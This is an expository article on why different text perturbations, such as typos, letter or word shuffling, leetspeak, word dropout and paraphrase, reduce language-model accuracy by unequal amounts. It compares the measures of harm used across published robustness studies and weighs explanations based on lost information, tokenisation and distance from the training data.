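# Why Some Input Perturbations Harm Neural Language Models More Than Others

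## Text perturbations, tokens and the question of unequal harm

A text perturbation is a rule for altering an input text, such as replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard or shuffling the words of a sentence. Perturbations are used to test neural language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Researchers test a model on a set of clean questions and again on perturbed copies. The model's robustness to that perturbation is its accuracy on the perturbed copies minus its accuracy on the clean questions. This difference is usually negative, and a lower value means more harm.

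Some perturbations harm a model much more than others. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025, answered 78.64% of the clean questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 4.28 percentage points with typos, 4.56 with the deletion of stop words (short function words such as "the" and "of") and 6.49 with random runs of extra spaces. Spaces around punctuation marks lowered its accuracy by only 0.19 points, and rewording with different vocabulary by 0.08. Some of these gaps may come from the strength of the perturbation rather than its type, because the test's default strengths are not equivalent. The typo rule selects each word with a probability of one half, while extra spaces follow each character with a probability of one tenth. But researchers have found similar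 differences since 2017, in very different models and tasks, and have not agreed on an explanation.

### What a perturbation alters

Researchers usually sort perturbations by the unit they alter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) perturbed characters by inserting, deleting, repeating and swapping letters, replacing them with characters on adjacent keys, changing their case, and replacing words with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list. Other character perturbations replace a letter with a visually similar one, such as an accented form, or with a digit, as in leetspeak.

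Word-level perturbations drop, repeat or reorder words, or replace them with synonyms. Synonym replacement can be clumsy, as when Moradi and Samwald's rule turned "precious stone" into "valued rock". The same name can refer to different operations at the character and word levels. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), "insertion" at the character level adds random characters, but at the word level it adds words that a second language model has predicted to fit the context. Changes to spacing don't clearly belong to either level, since adding a single space can turn one word into two.

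Perturbations of whole sentences reword the text or change its style. The software service *perturber* (2026) can paraphrase text, simplify it, translate it into another language and back, or rewrite it in a formal, casual, academic, legal or child-like register. A language model does the rewriting and may also tidy the text up, which complicates the test. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may explain why some paraphrases raised scores. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model with publicly available weights, scored 43.48% on the original questions and 46.71% on freely paraphrased ones.

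Some experiments combine different kinds of perturbation in a single test condition. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) swaps characters and then deletes words, so a drop in performance under that condition cannot be attributed to either perturbation alone.

Kinds of perturbation also differ in how reliably they preserve meaning. Moradi and Samwald showed perturbed sentences to 20 people. For character-level changes, repeated words and changes of verb form, the participants judged 94% of the samples understandable and unchanged in meaning. For deletion, synonyms, negation and word order, they judged 49% no longer meaningful, and a further 12% meaningful but in need of a different label. Romanou and colleagues use a narrower test, under which a perturbation preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the information needed to reach it survives. A language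 model applying this test flagged only five failures in 2,400 samples of typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. Deleting "the" from an exam question is much less likely to change its meaning than deleting a random word from a short one, which partly explains the difference between the two results.

Under most of these rules, the edits don't depend on the model being tested. Adversarial perturbations come from a search for the edits that damage a particular model most.

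The running example is a question from TREC, a dataset of questions that Moradi and Samwald used. The five altered versions below were constructed for illustration.

| Perturbation | Unit altered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | How many hearts does an octopus have? |
| Keyboard typo | character | How many hearts does an octopys have? |
| Digits for letters | character | H0w many h3arts d03s an 0ct0pus hav3? |
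| Dropped words | word | How many hearts octopus have? |
| Shuffled words | word | an have hearts How octopus does many? |
| Paraphrase | sentence | What is the number of hearts in an octopus? |

The answer is three in every row, and a patient reader can probably recover the question each time. The visible size of an edit is a poor guide to its harm. The typo changes one letter of thirty and the digits replace seven. The paraphrase rewrites most of the sentence, yet paraphrase was the perturbation that had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

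### From text to tokens to hidden states

Most current language models receive text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, each often a word or part of a word. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these units. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text. Frequent words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare strings are split into several. A tokeniser with "octopus" in its vocabulary can represent the word as one token, but it probably has no entry for the misspelling "octopys" and might split it into "oct", "op" and "ys".

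A one-letter typo can replace one token with several. Shuffling tokens leaves their number and identity unchanged, as Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Perturbations Propagate*, a study of what perturbations do inside a model. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares typos, which change the visible text, with retokenisation, which keeps every letter and changes only where the text is split into tokens.

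The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and other tokens in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The large version of BERT, a model that Moradi and Samwald tested, has 24 layers, and each hidden state has 1,024 numbers. The model computes its output, such as a category or the probabilities of the next token, from the last layer's hidden states. A perturbation changes the vectors that enter the first layer, and its effect may grow or shrink from one layer to the next.

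Models acquire these computations in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict hidden or following tokens in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as questions labelled by type. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that one model can attempt many tasks from a description alone. These stages matter for interpreting the experiments, which test models tuned in different ways. Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned each model separately for each task, on clean text only, while most recent tests give a question directly to an instruction-tuned model. In both cases, the pretraining text may have contained typos, odd spacing or leetspeak in amounts the experimenters did not control.

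### How the question arose

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems on text with several kinds of misspelling. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One French-to-English system, which built its representation of each word from the word's characters, scored 42.54 on clean text. It scored 17.42 on text with real human misspellings, 10.52 with two adjacent letters swapped in each word, 9.71 with all letters except the first and last scrambled, 8.26 with one keyboard typo per word, and 1.71 with every letter scrambled.

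Belinkov and Bisk had expected a keyboard typo to be much easier to handle than the scrambles, since it leaves most of the word intact. But it harmed this system more than scrambling the interior of the word did. Belinkov and Bisk suggested that a new character breaks the letter patterns a system has learned. The figure for human misspellings is harder to interpret, because their list of errors covered only 41% of the words in the French test text.

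They also built a system that represented each word by the average of its letters' vectors. An average ignores order, so scrambling a word's letters could not affect this system. It scored 34.26 on scrambled French but 4.27 on keyboard typos. Full scrambling ruined the first system but not this one, so no ranking of perturbations by harm can hold for every model.

Moradi and Samwald widened the comparison to 14 perturbations, four models and five tasks. On the TREC task of classifying questions by type, BERT scored 90.4 on clean questions. With at most one perturbation per question, it scored 89.3 when a word was repeated, 76.1 when a letter was replaced by its keyboard neighbour, 65.7 when synonyms replaced words and 58.4 when a common misspelling appeared. The synonym score comes from 200 hand-checked samples rather than the full test set, so small differences between it and the other scores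 mean little. The gap between repeating a word and misspelling one is large, at more than 30 points.

In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) asked why natural language processing (NLP) models are "less robust to some perturbations than others". They observed that earlier benchmarks had shown such differences but had not explained why they occur. This is true of the benchmarks in general, which suggested likely causes without testing them, although the design of Belinkov and Bisk's letter-averaging system does explain one difference. Zhang and colleagues proposed a measurable cause, how easily a model learns to detect a perturbation, and tested it on eight perturbations.

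### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Zhang and colleagues ask why one perturbation harms a given model more than another perturbation does. This question is easy to confuse with the questions of why perturbations harm some models more than others and why they do any harm at all.

Differences between models can be just as large. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, asked 41 models to identify what a user wanted from a voice assistant. Typos lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 percentage points, Qwen2-7B-Instruct by 11.7 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 25.9. The exact values are uncertain because they come from 500 requests and a single random draw of typos, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide spread. Nor does size explain it, since all three models have about seven billion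 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *LANTERN* (2026) also found that robustness depended on the model and the dataset, with no clear correlation with model size.

A perturbation can appear harmless because it leaves the input unchanged. In the same experiment, converting the requests to lower case did not change accuracy at all in any of the 28 models with reasonable clean accuracy, most likely because the requests were already in lower case.

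Adding a letter to a word lowered the score of ELMo, an older model that builds its word representations from characters, from 84.8 to 80.4 on Moradi and Samwald's TREC questions. The same change lowered the score of BERT, which uses word pieces, from 90.4 to 77.4. Reordering words hurt ELMo more, lowering its score to 62.9 and BERT's to 74.5. A good explanation of why insertions and reorderings differ in harm should also predict this reversal. However, ELMo and BERT also differ in architecture, size and score on unperturbed text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using characters rather than word pieces.

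The question of why models suffer at all needs separate treatment because a correct answer to it can be useless for the other two. Belinkov and Bisk blamed training on clean text. That may well be right, but it applies equally to a swapped letter and a scrambled word, and so cannot by itself say which does more damage. An explanation of unequal harm needs a quantity that differs between perturbations. Researchers have proposed or measured several, which fall under five candidate explanations:

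- Loss of information: a perturbation does more harm when it removes more of what the task requires.
- Distance from the training data: a perturbation does more harm when the resulting text is less like the text on which the model trained.
- Re-segmentation: a perturbation does more harm when it changes more of the tokens into which the tokeniser splits the words.
- Learnability: a perturbation does more harm when the model can learn from few examples to tell perturbed inputs from clean ones.
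- Internal representations: a perturbation does more harm when it moves the hidden states further from their clean values, or disturbs those on which the answer depends.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the quantities they rely on often rise together. "0ct0pus" is rare in ordinary text, probably splits into unusual tokens and should be easy to detect. In their 2022 slides, Zhang and colleagues suggested that digit-for-letter substitutions are highly learnable because they strongly affect tokenisation. They suggested that spacing changes and doubled punctuation are less learnable because they affect tokenisation weakly or because similar noise already occurs in pretraining text. Heavy damage from leetspeak would therefore fit several explanations. Perturbations for which the explanations predict different amounts of harm are more informative, such as shuffling, which keeps nearly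 every token but destroys the order, or retokenisation, which changes the tokens without losing information.

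## How the harm of two perturbations is compared

Testing any of these explanations requires ranking perturbations by harm. The ranking depends on how much of each perturbation the experimenter applies and what the experimenter measures, and published experiments differ in both.

### Measures of harm

Most benchmarks measure harm by accuracy. If a model has accuracy $A$ on clean inputs and $A^*$ on perturbed copies of them, then

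$$\text{robustness} = A^* - A, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{A^*}{A}.$$

*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), which compares BERT with a model that reads text as images, reports the percentage of clean accuracy that typos remove, which is the complement of retention. For one model on one task, robustness and retention always rank perturbations in the same order, because the clean accuracy $A$ is the same for all of them. The two measures can disagree when clean accuracies differ. For example, a fall from 90% to 80% is 10 points and leaves 89% of the clean accuracy, while a fall from 50% to 41% is only 9 points but leaves 82%.

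Neither measure corrects for guessing. On questions with two possible answers, random choice scores about 50%, so a model that starts at 55% can lose only about five points before it is at chance. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020), a study of questions about what a pronoun refers to, makes this point about models that already scored low on the unperturbed questions. Accuracy can even rise under perturbation, as in *LANTERN*, where two versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scored higher on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro when the questions contained typos. A small rise may be luck, since a model that guesses many answers can guess more of them correctly the second time.

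A difference in accuracy equals the share of answers that a perturbation turns from wrong to right minus the share it turns from right to wrong. If a perturbation spoils 10% of a model's answers and corrects another 10%, the difference is zero. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often answers change separately from how often they are correct.

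Other measures need no correct answer. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a model finds a text $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{NLL}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\log\frac{1}{p_1} + \log\frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{p_T}\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading the tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An NLL of 3.9 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 50, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

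NLL measures harm only if $y$ is the same text in both conditions, such as the clean continuation of a passage with a perturbed opening. If $y$ is the perturbed text, a high NLL means that the model assigns the text low probability, which may or may not make the model perform badly. Treating this NLL as harm would also make the second candidate explanation, distance from the training data, true almost by definition.

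Output divergence compares what the model writes after the clean input, $y$, with what it writes after the perturbed one, $\hat{y}$:

$$\text{output divergence} = \frac{\text{EditDistance}(y,\hat{y})}{\max(|y|,|\hat{y}|)}.$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one output into the other, normalized to range from 0 for identical outputs to 1. It counts both harmless rewordings and errors as changes.

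Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares the model's probabilities for the next token before it writes anything. If $p$ is the distribution after the clean input and $q$ the distribution after the perturbed one, then

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q),$$

where $D(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{m(t)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the vocabulary. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers JS to plain Kullback–Leibler divergence because JS is symmetric, bounded and numerically stable when the two distributions barely overlap. It runs from 0 to log 2, or about 0.693. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, report it as "retained agreement", 1 − JS. This quantity can't fall below 0.307, so a value of 0.31 means almost total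 disagreement. The most probable token, and with it the model's answer, can stay the same while JS rises considerably.

### What a perturbation rate counts

Tao and colleagues tested a panel of language models at a perturbation rate of 10% and found that JS averaged 0.30 under random character replacement and 0.17 under word dropout. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of characters and the second a share of words.

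If noise replaces each character independently with probability $e$, a word of $L$ letters survives intact only if all $L$ letters do. The probability that noise alters the word is therefore

$$1 - (1-e)^L.$$

At a character rate of $e = 0.1$ and a word length of $L = 5$, 41% of words are altered, compared with 10% when the experimenter drops whole words at the same nominal rate. A character rate of about 2.1% would alter 10% of five-letter words. A rate of 30% alters 83% of them and a rate of 50% alters 97%, so this count hardly distinguishes between rates in the upper half of the scale.

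The formula also shows that character noise alters long words more often than short ones. At a rate of 10% per character, it alters "octopus" 52% of the time and "an" 19% of the time, whereas word dropout removes both equally often. Long words tend to carry more of a sentence's content, so character noise affects content-bearing words more often than word dropout does, even when both alter the same total number of words.

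Some experimenters set the rate of character edits per word or per token. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) inserts one typo every two, three or four words of a legal question. One typo every four words affects 25% of the words but, if each word has five letters, only 5% of the letters. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* sets the typo rate per token to compare typos with retokenisation on a similar scale.

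A nominal rate can also overstate how much of the text changed. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) replaced words with real human misspellings at a per-word rate of 0.6, but this changed only 15.9% of words, because a list of common misspellings has no entry for most words. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) reports results after the loss of 90% of a prompt, but it describes deleting 10% of the remaining tokens at each of up to ten steps, which would leave 35% of the deletable tokens after all ten.

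### Six perturbations of GPT-2

Chan and colleagues applied six perturbations to 300 Wikipedia passages and measured output divergence and NLL in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The NLL on clean text was 3.917. Character substitution replaces a character with a random letter, digit or punctuation mark, while the typo rule uses a character from an adjacent key. Token substitution uses any token from the vocabulary, while word substitution uses only alphabetic tokens. Shuffling permutes the tokens inside one continuous window, and its rate is the window's length as a share of the passage.

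| Perturbation | Output divergence at 5% | at 30% | at 50% | NLL at 5% | at 30% | at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character substitution | 0.544 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 6.096 | 7.213 | 6.732 |
| Keyboard typo | 0.514 | 0.796 | 0.852 | 5.908 | 7.194 | 6.963 |
| Token substitution | 0.179 | 0.577 | 0.669 | 4.806 | 8.569 | 10.238 |
| Word substitution | 0.205 | 0.569 | 0.661 | 4.674 | 7.376 | 8.561 |
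| Synonym substitution | 0.130 | 0.421 | 0.543 | 4.212 | 5.427 | 6.069 |
| Token shuffling | 0.111 | 0.387 | 0.507 | 4.372 | 6.016 | 6.929 |

At a perturbation rate of 30%, character substitution changes the generated text far more than token substitution does (output divergence of 0.883 against 0.577) but gives a lower NLL (7.21 against 8.57). The NLL ranking also changes with the rate. Of the six perturbations, character substitution has the highest NLL at 5% and the second lowest at 50%, although it has the highest output divergence at every rate tested.

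Much of the gap between character and word substitution arises because character substitution alters more words at the same rate. At 5%, it alters about 23% of five-letter words. A rough correction, which Chan and colleagues do not make, is to compare it with word substitution at 23%. Word substitution produced a divergence of 0.205 at 5% and 0.569 at 30%, and a straight line between those points gives 0.46 at 23%. This shrinks the gap from 0.34 to about 0.08. The true gap is probably smaller, because divergence under word substitution rises fastest at low rates and so lies above the straight line. The estimate for word substitution is 0.40 if words average four letters and 0.52 if they average six. For NLL, the same correction reverses the order by raising the figure for word substitution from 4.67 to about 6.58, above the 6.10 for character substitution.

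The meaning of this reversal depends on which text the NLL is computed on. In their appendix, Chan and colleagues define it on a sequence that is "either clean or perturbed", and the formula conditions each token on the earlier tokens of that same sequence. They also call it an output sequence, which leaves some doubt. But their search for adversarial edits maximises the NLL of the edited input, which suggests that the NLL is measured on the input, and the values in the table fit that reading. A token drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 has an average NLL of at least log 50,257, or 10.8 nats, under any model. At a rate of 30%, the random tokens alone would therefore contribute at least 3.2 of the 8.57 nats, even if they made no other token harder to predict. Random characters come from a set of fewer than a hundred, so a model can predict them with a much lower NLL once its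 context contains a lot of noise. This probably explains why the NLL of character substitution falls as the rate rises from 30% to 50%.

Averaging over tokens distorts the comparison further. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, write NLL as the total loss on a text divided by its number of tokens, and point out that this is unfair when the same text has been split into different numbers of tokens. A similar problem arises within a single model, because character substitution breaks words into more tokens while token substitution keeps the number fixed. *Ask a Local* (2025) notes that the later tokens of a word are usually easier to predict than the first, so a word split into many tokens gets a lower average loss. If character substitution at 30% increased the number of tokens by 19%, its total loss would equal that of token substitution. At that rate,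 83% of five-letter words are altered, so the real increase is almost certainly larger.

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes avoids this problem when a perturbation doesn't change that number, as when it replaces one ordinary character with another. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this division doesn't make models with different tokenisers comparable. Even untrained models that give every token the same probability get different scores per byte, depending on their vocabularies.

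Comparisons between models also need a correction for each model's NLL on clean text. With 5% of tokens replaced, the average NLL of four GPT-2 models was 0.438 higher than that of two Qwen2.5 models. The gap was already 0.592 on clean text, so the perturbation raised the GPT-2 average less than the Qwen2.5 average.

### Over-reaction and failure to react

All of these measures record change, but some changes are correct. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) distinguishes invariance, stability under edits that preserve meaning, from equivariance, a suitable response to edits that alter it. Equivariance is harder to test because someone has to work out how each edit changes the right answer. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) specifies that whether an edit preserves meaning is a property of the perturbation, not of the model.

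*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) tested dialogue systems for both kinds of failure. A system that gives the same reply to "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee" has ignored the negation. In a similar test in *What BERT is not* (2019), BERT preferred a true completion to a false one for every sentence of the form "A robin is a ...", but for none of the form "A robin is not a ...". Negation still causes problems in recent models, though less uniform ones. When *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tested 16 models on moral dilemmas, negated wording affected every model's stance by more than random sampling would explain.

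Accuracy can fall because a model reacts to an edit that preserves meaning, or because it fails to react to an edit that changes the correct answer when the experimenter has updated the answer key. If the experimenter keeps the old key after such a change, the model loses accuracy by answering correctly. For example, if word dropout turns "the film was not good" into "the film was good", a classifier that now correctly labels the review positive would be marked wrong under the old key. With the old labels, even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on at least the 12% of samples that Moradi and Samwald's participants would have relabelled after edits such as deletion and negation.

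Ismailov and Asanova studied this ambiguity by altering 50 programming problems, asking six models for solutions and running the resulting programs against the tests for the original problems. After the heaviest deletion, 85% of programs still passed if the prompt kept the descriptive name of the function to be written. With a neutral name, the median pass rate was 65%, so part of the apparent robustness came from the descriptive name. When a decisive word was swapped, such as "max" for "min", 46% still passed, which means that the model overlooked the change and solved the original problem. The share that adapted correctly is probably below the remaining 54%, because programs can also fail through ordinary bugs, and the models failed about 8–15% of the unaltered problems.

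High robustness is ambiguous too. A model that chooses option B for every question has a robustness of zero under any perturbation that does not change the answer key, because its accuracy stays the same. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about generic, template-like answers, which are perfectly stable but show no sensitivity to the case. Zhang and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by using only perturbations that should not change the correct label, and by testing models they had trained on the task.

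### Matching two perturbations

One way to compare two perturbations fairly is to match the share of words they alter, but they may still differ in which words they change and how badly. In *Unsure but Certain*, human misspellings changed 15.9% of the words in a set of school mathematics problems, which the paper treats as comparable to its main condition, where characters were transposed at a rate of 0.15. LLaDA, an openly available language model, solved 76.5% of the problems with human misspellings and 37% with transpositions. The misspellings left every numeral intact, and changing a number in a mathematics problem changes its answer. The numerals may not explain the whole gap, because the two conditions also differ in the kind of misspelling.

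A second way is to match the perturbations on token-edit distance, divided by the length of the clean token sequence. With GPT-2's tokeniser and a rate of 10%, Tao and colleagues measured a distance of 0.11 for word dropout and 0.71 for character replacement. If distance grows in proportion to the rate, a character rate of roughly 1.5% would match 10% word dropout. The re-segmentation explanation relies on this distance, so any difference in harm that remains after matching must have another source. A difference does remain, at least inside the models, where a word edit displaced the representation about three times as far as a character edit at equal token-edit distance. Matching does not control for lost information, since a reader can often recover a misspelt word but has to guess a missing one. A match for one tokeniser may also fail for another, because the ratio between the two distances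 ranged from 6.2 to 9.8 across the five tokenisers tested.

The third option is to match difficulty for human readers, by adjusting each perturbation until people lose the same amount of accuracy on the same task. This comes closest to keeping the information left in the text constant, and it suits the question of whether a model does worse than it needs to. But the perturbations that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. In the 2020 study of pronoun questions, the models changed their answers most often after word-level edits, such as a synonym or a change of grammatical number. People had more trouble with sentence-level edits, such as an inserted relative clause or a switch between active and passive. Two perturbations that are equally hard for people can therefore differ greatly in how many words and tokens they alter, and in how often similar text appeared in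 the model's training data. The match also holds only for the readers tested and the time they had.

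## Loss of information the task needs

The simplest candidate explanation is that a perturbation harms a model in proportion to the information it destroys, counting only information that the task requires. To state this exactly, let $X$ be the clean text, $X'$ the perturbed text and $Y$ the correct answer. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. The relevant loss is

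$$I(X;Y) - I(X';Y).$$

This difference is never negative, because a perturbation rule that works from the text alone cannot add information about the answer. The difference is also at most $H(X \mid X')$, the uncertainty that remains about the clean text given the perturbed text.

This explanation assumes that perturbations differ in how much of the clean text a reader can recover, and that tasks differ in which parts of the text they use. English grammar allows few ways to reorder the shuffled question "an have hearts How octopus does many?", so a reader can recover the original. Shuffling "Ann owes Bob money", however, makes it unclear who is in debt. That loss matters if the task is to name the debtor, but not if it is to decide whether the sentence is about money.

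Defined this way, the loss depends on the text and the task but not on the model. It determines how much a perturbation would harm a perfect reader. The perturbation can harm a real model more if the model fails to use information that is still in the text.

### Typo edits and shuffled letters

*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) corrupts the words of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in two ways. The typo rule makes four successive edits to each selected word: it deletes an inner letter, replaces a character with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, swaps two neighbouring characters and inserts a random letter. The shuffling rule puts all the letters of the word in random order. "World" might become "w0adl" under the typo rule and "rodlw" under shuffling. Both rules skip numerals and words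 of one or two letters.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Typos, 30% of words | Shuffled, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode off | 94.1 | 48.2 | 71.6 | 1.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 79.8 | 6.9 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 91.9 | 16.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking mode off | 59.0 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

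Zhuo and colleagues found that shuffling the letters within words did less harm than typos in all 14 model settings and at all four shares of altered words they tested. Both kinds of edit altered the same number of words, so that number cannot explain the gap. Zhuo and colleagues also judge that shuffling disrupts tokenisation more than typos do, although they did not measure this. They attribute the gap to lost information, because shuffling keeps every letter of a word while typos remove some letters and add others.

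A shuffled string of five different letters has 120 possible originals. To undo the four typo edits on a five-letter word, a reader must choose which of five letters to remove, which of three neighbouring pairs to swap back, which of four characters to replace (each with about five likely replacements), and which of 26 letters to restore and in which of three inner gaps. By this rough count, there are up to 5 × 3 × 20 × 78, or about 23,000, candidates. Many of these coincide and very few are English words, but the typo rule still leaves a reader with far more to guess than shuffling does.

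The count may also explain why the edits do so much more damage in combination. Zhuo and colleagues found that none of the four, applied alone, lowered accuracy by more than 40%. Deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, which fits the number of candidates each leaves for a five-letter word (78 and 6, respectively). But a swap leaves only four candidates and still harmed the model more than an insertion did.

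Qwen3-30B often wrote out a cleaned version of the problem before solving it, so recovery can be measured more directly. With 30% of words affected, 86.0% of its responses contained a correct restoration under shuffling and 67.3% under typos. With all words affected, these fell to 47.7% and 16.2%. Zhuo and colleagues used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, and its judgments were evidently lenient. When every word had typos, only 3.3% of the restorations judged correct led to a right answer, although the model solves 94.1% of the clean problems. Under full shuffling, 62.6% did, so the true gap in recovery between shuffling and typos is probably wider than reported.

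The smallest model's results limit what this experiment can show. With the letters shuffled within every word, Qwen3-0.6B solved 0.8% of the problems and DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4%. No letters were lost, so keeping the information in the text helps only a model that can use it. The typo rule also puts digits and symbols inside words, so its extra harm may come partly from the unfamiliar strings this creates.

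### Words that become identical

Shuffling letters loses information when two words contain the same letters. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured how often this happens in English. For example, "from" and "form" both begin with "f", end with "m" and have "r" and "o" in between. Sorting the inner letters alphabetically turns both words into "form", so a model can then distinguish them only by context. Randomly shuffling the inner letters loses the same amount of information, because it can produce either spelling from either word.

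Sperduti and Moreo found 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. When they sorted only the inner letters of each word, 1,372 words (0.12%) became identical to another word. When they sorted all the letters, which also makes "who" and "how" identical, the number rose to 13,904 (1.27%).

These percentages count each distinct word once, so they understate how often a reader meets an ambiguous word, because common words such as "from", "could" and "there" collide with other words. Multiplying the number of colliding words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences for inner sorting and 36 million for full sorting. These are roughly 2.5% and 36% of the corpus's approximately 100 million running words, and they are ambiguous out of context. The loss from inner sorting is still tiny. Nearly all of its collisions are between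 two words, and choosing between two words takes at most one bit, so the average loss is at most 0.025 bits per word.

Context removes much of the remaining ambiguity. Sperduti and Moreo hid each colliding word and had BERT score the candidates. The correct word scored highest 96.6% of the time for inner sorting and 97.0% for full sorting. These figures overstate how much context helps, because the surrounding words were unscrambled and because always choosing the more common candidate, such as "with" over "whit", would also score well.

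Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on clean text, one on text with each word's inner letters sorted and one on text with all of each word's letters sorted. A model trained only on sorted spellings is familiar with them, so this design largely separates the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliarity. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the clean-text model averaged 0.712, the inner-sorted model 0.675 and the fully sorted model 0.694. After four times as much training, the inner-sorted model reached 0.709, while the fully sorted model stayed at 0.694.

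Sperduti and Moreo conclude that inner sorting merely obscures information and that full sorting destroys some. Their evidence is weak. They gave the clean model no extra training, and after equal training the fully sorted model did better than the inner-sorted one, although their conclusion implies that it should do worse. The experiment does show that a model can do nearly as well on these tasks without the order of inner letters. Yet Belinkov and Bisk's French translation system lost most of its score when the inner letters were scrambled. Translation may need more exact wording than GLUE does, but different words becoming indistinguishable is very unlikely to explain such a large loss.

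### Tasks that need word order and tasks that do not

The harm from shuffling a sentence's words ranges from almost none to severe, depending on the task. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in each of a set of examples that fine-tuned models had classified correctly, and measured the share of above-chance accuracy lost. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one content word in each sentence, scrambled the rest, and measured the share of clean accuracy that two multilingual models lost when filling the gap. The two measures are roughly comparable because chance accuracy is close to zero when a model has to name a missing word.

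| Task | What the model must decide | Share lost when words are shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 0.21 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 0.32 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 0.32 |
| QQP | whether two questions are duplicates | 0.34 |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 0.49 |
| Word prediction, five languages | which word is missing | 0.91–0.98 |
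| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.99 |

The ranking is roughly what the explanation predicts. The word "thrilling" shows that a review is positive wherever the word appears, whereas a grammaticality judgement depends on word order almost by definition. Predicting a missing word depends on which words were originally next to the gap, and scrambling the sentence moves the gap as well as the other words.

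The low figures show that these models made little use of word order, but they don't show that the tasks can be done without it. When Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns, producing questions like "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", accuracy on QQP against the original labels was still 86.9%. Such a swap often changes the meaning, so some of that apparent robustness is insensitivity to the change.

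Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the words of every sentence in the pretraining text and then fine-tuned the model on normal sentences. Its accuracy was on average only 3.3 points below that of a normally pretrained model. The test sentences were intact, so this result doesn't measure the harm from shuffled input. It also doesn't show that the tasks can be done without word order, because the model could learn to use order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues removed all information about word positions from the model, its accuracy on QNLI was 77.6%, compared with 92.5% for the normal model. On PAWS, which tests sentence pairs that share most of their words, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 57.2%, about the level of a model without pretraining. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022)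 responded to the 2021 result by showing that models trained on scrambled text retain some information about order, and that sensitivity to word order depends on the task and on how far words move.

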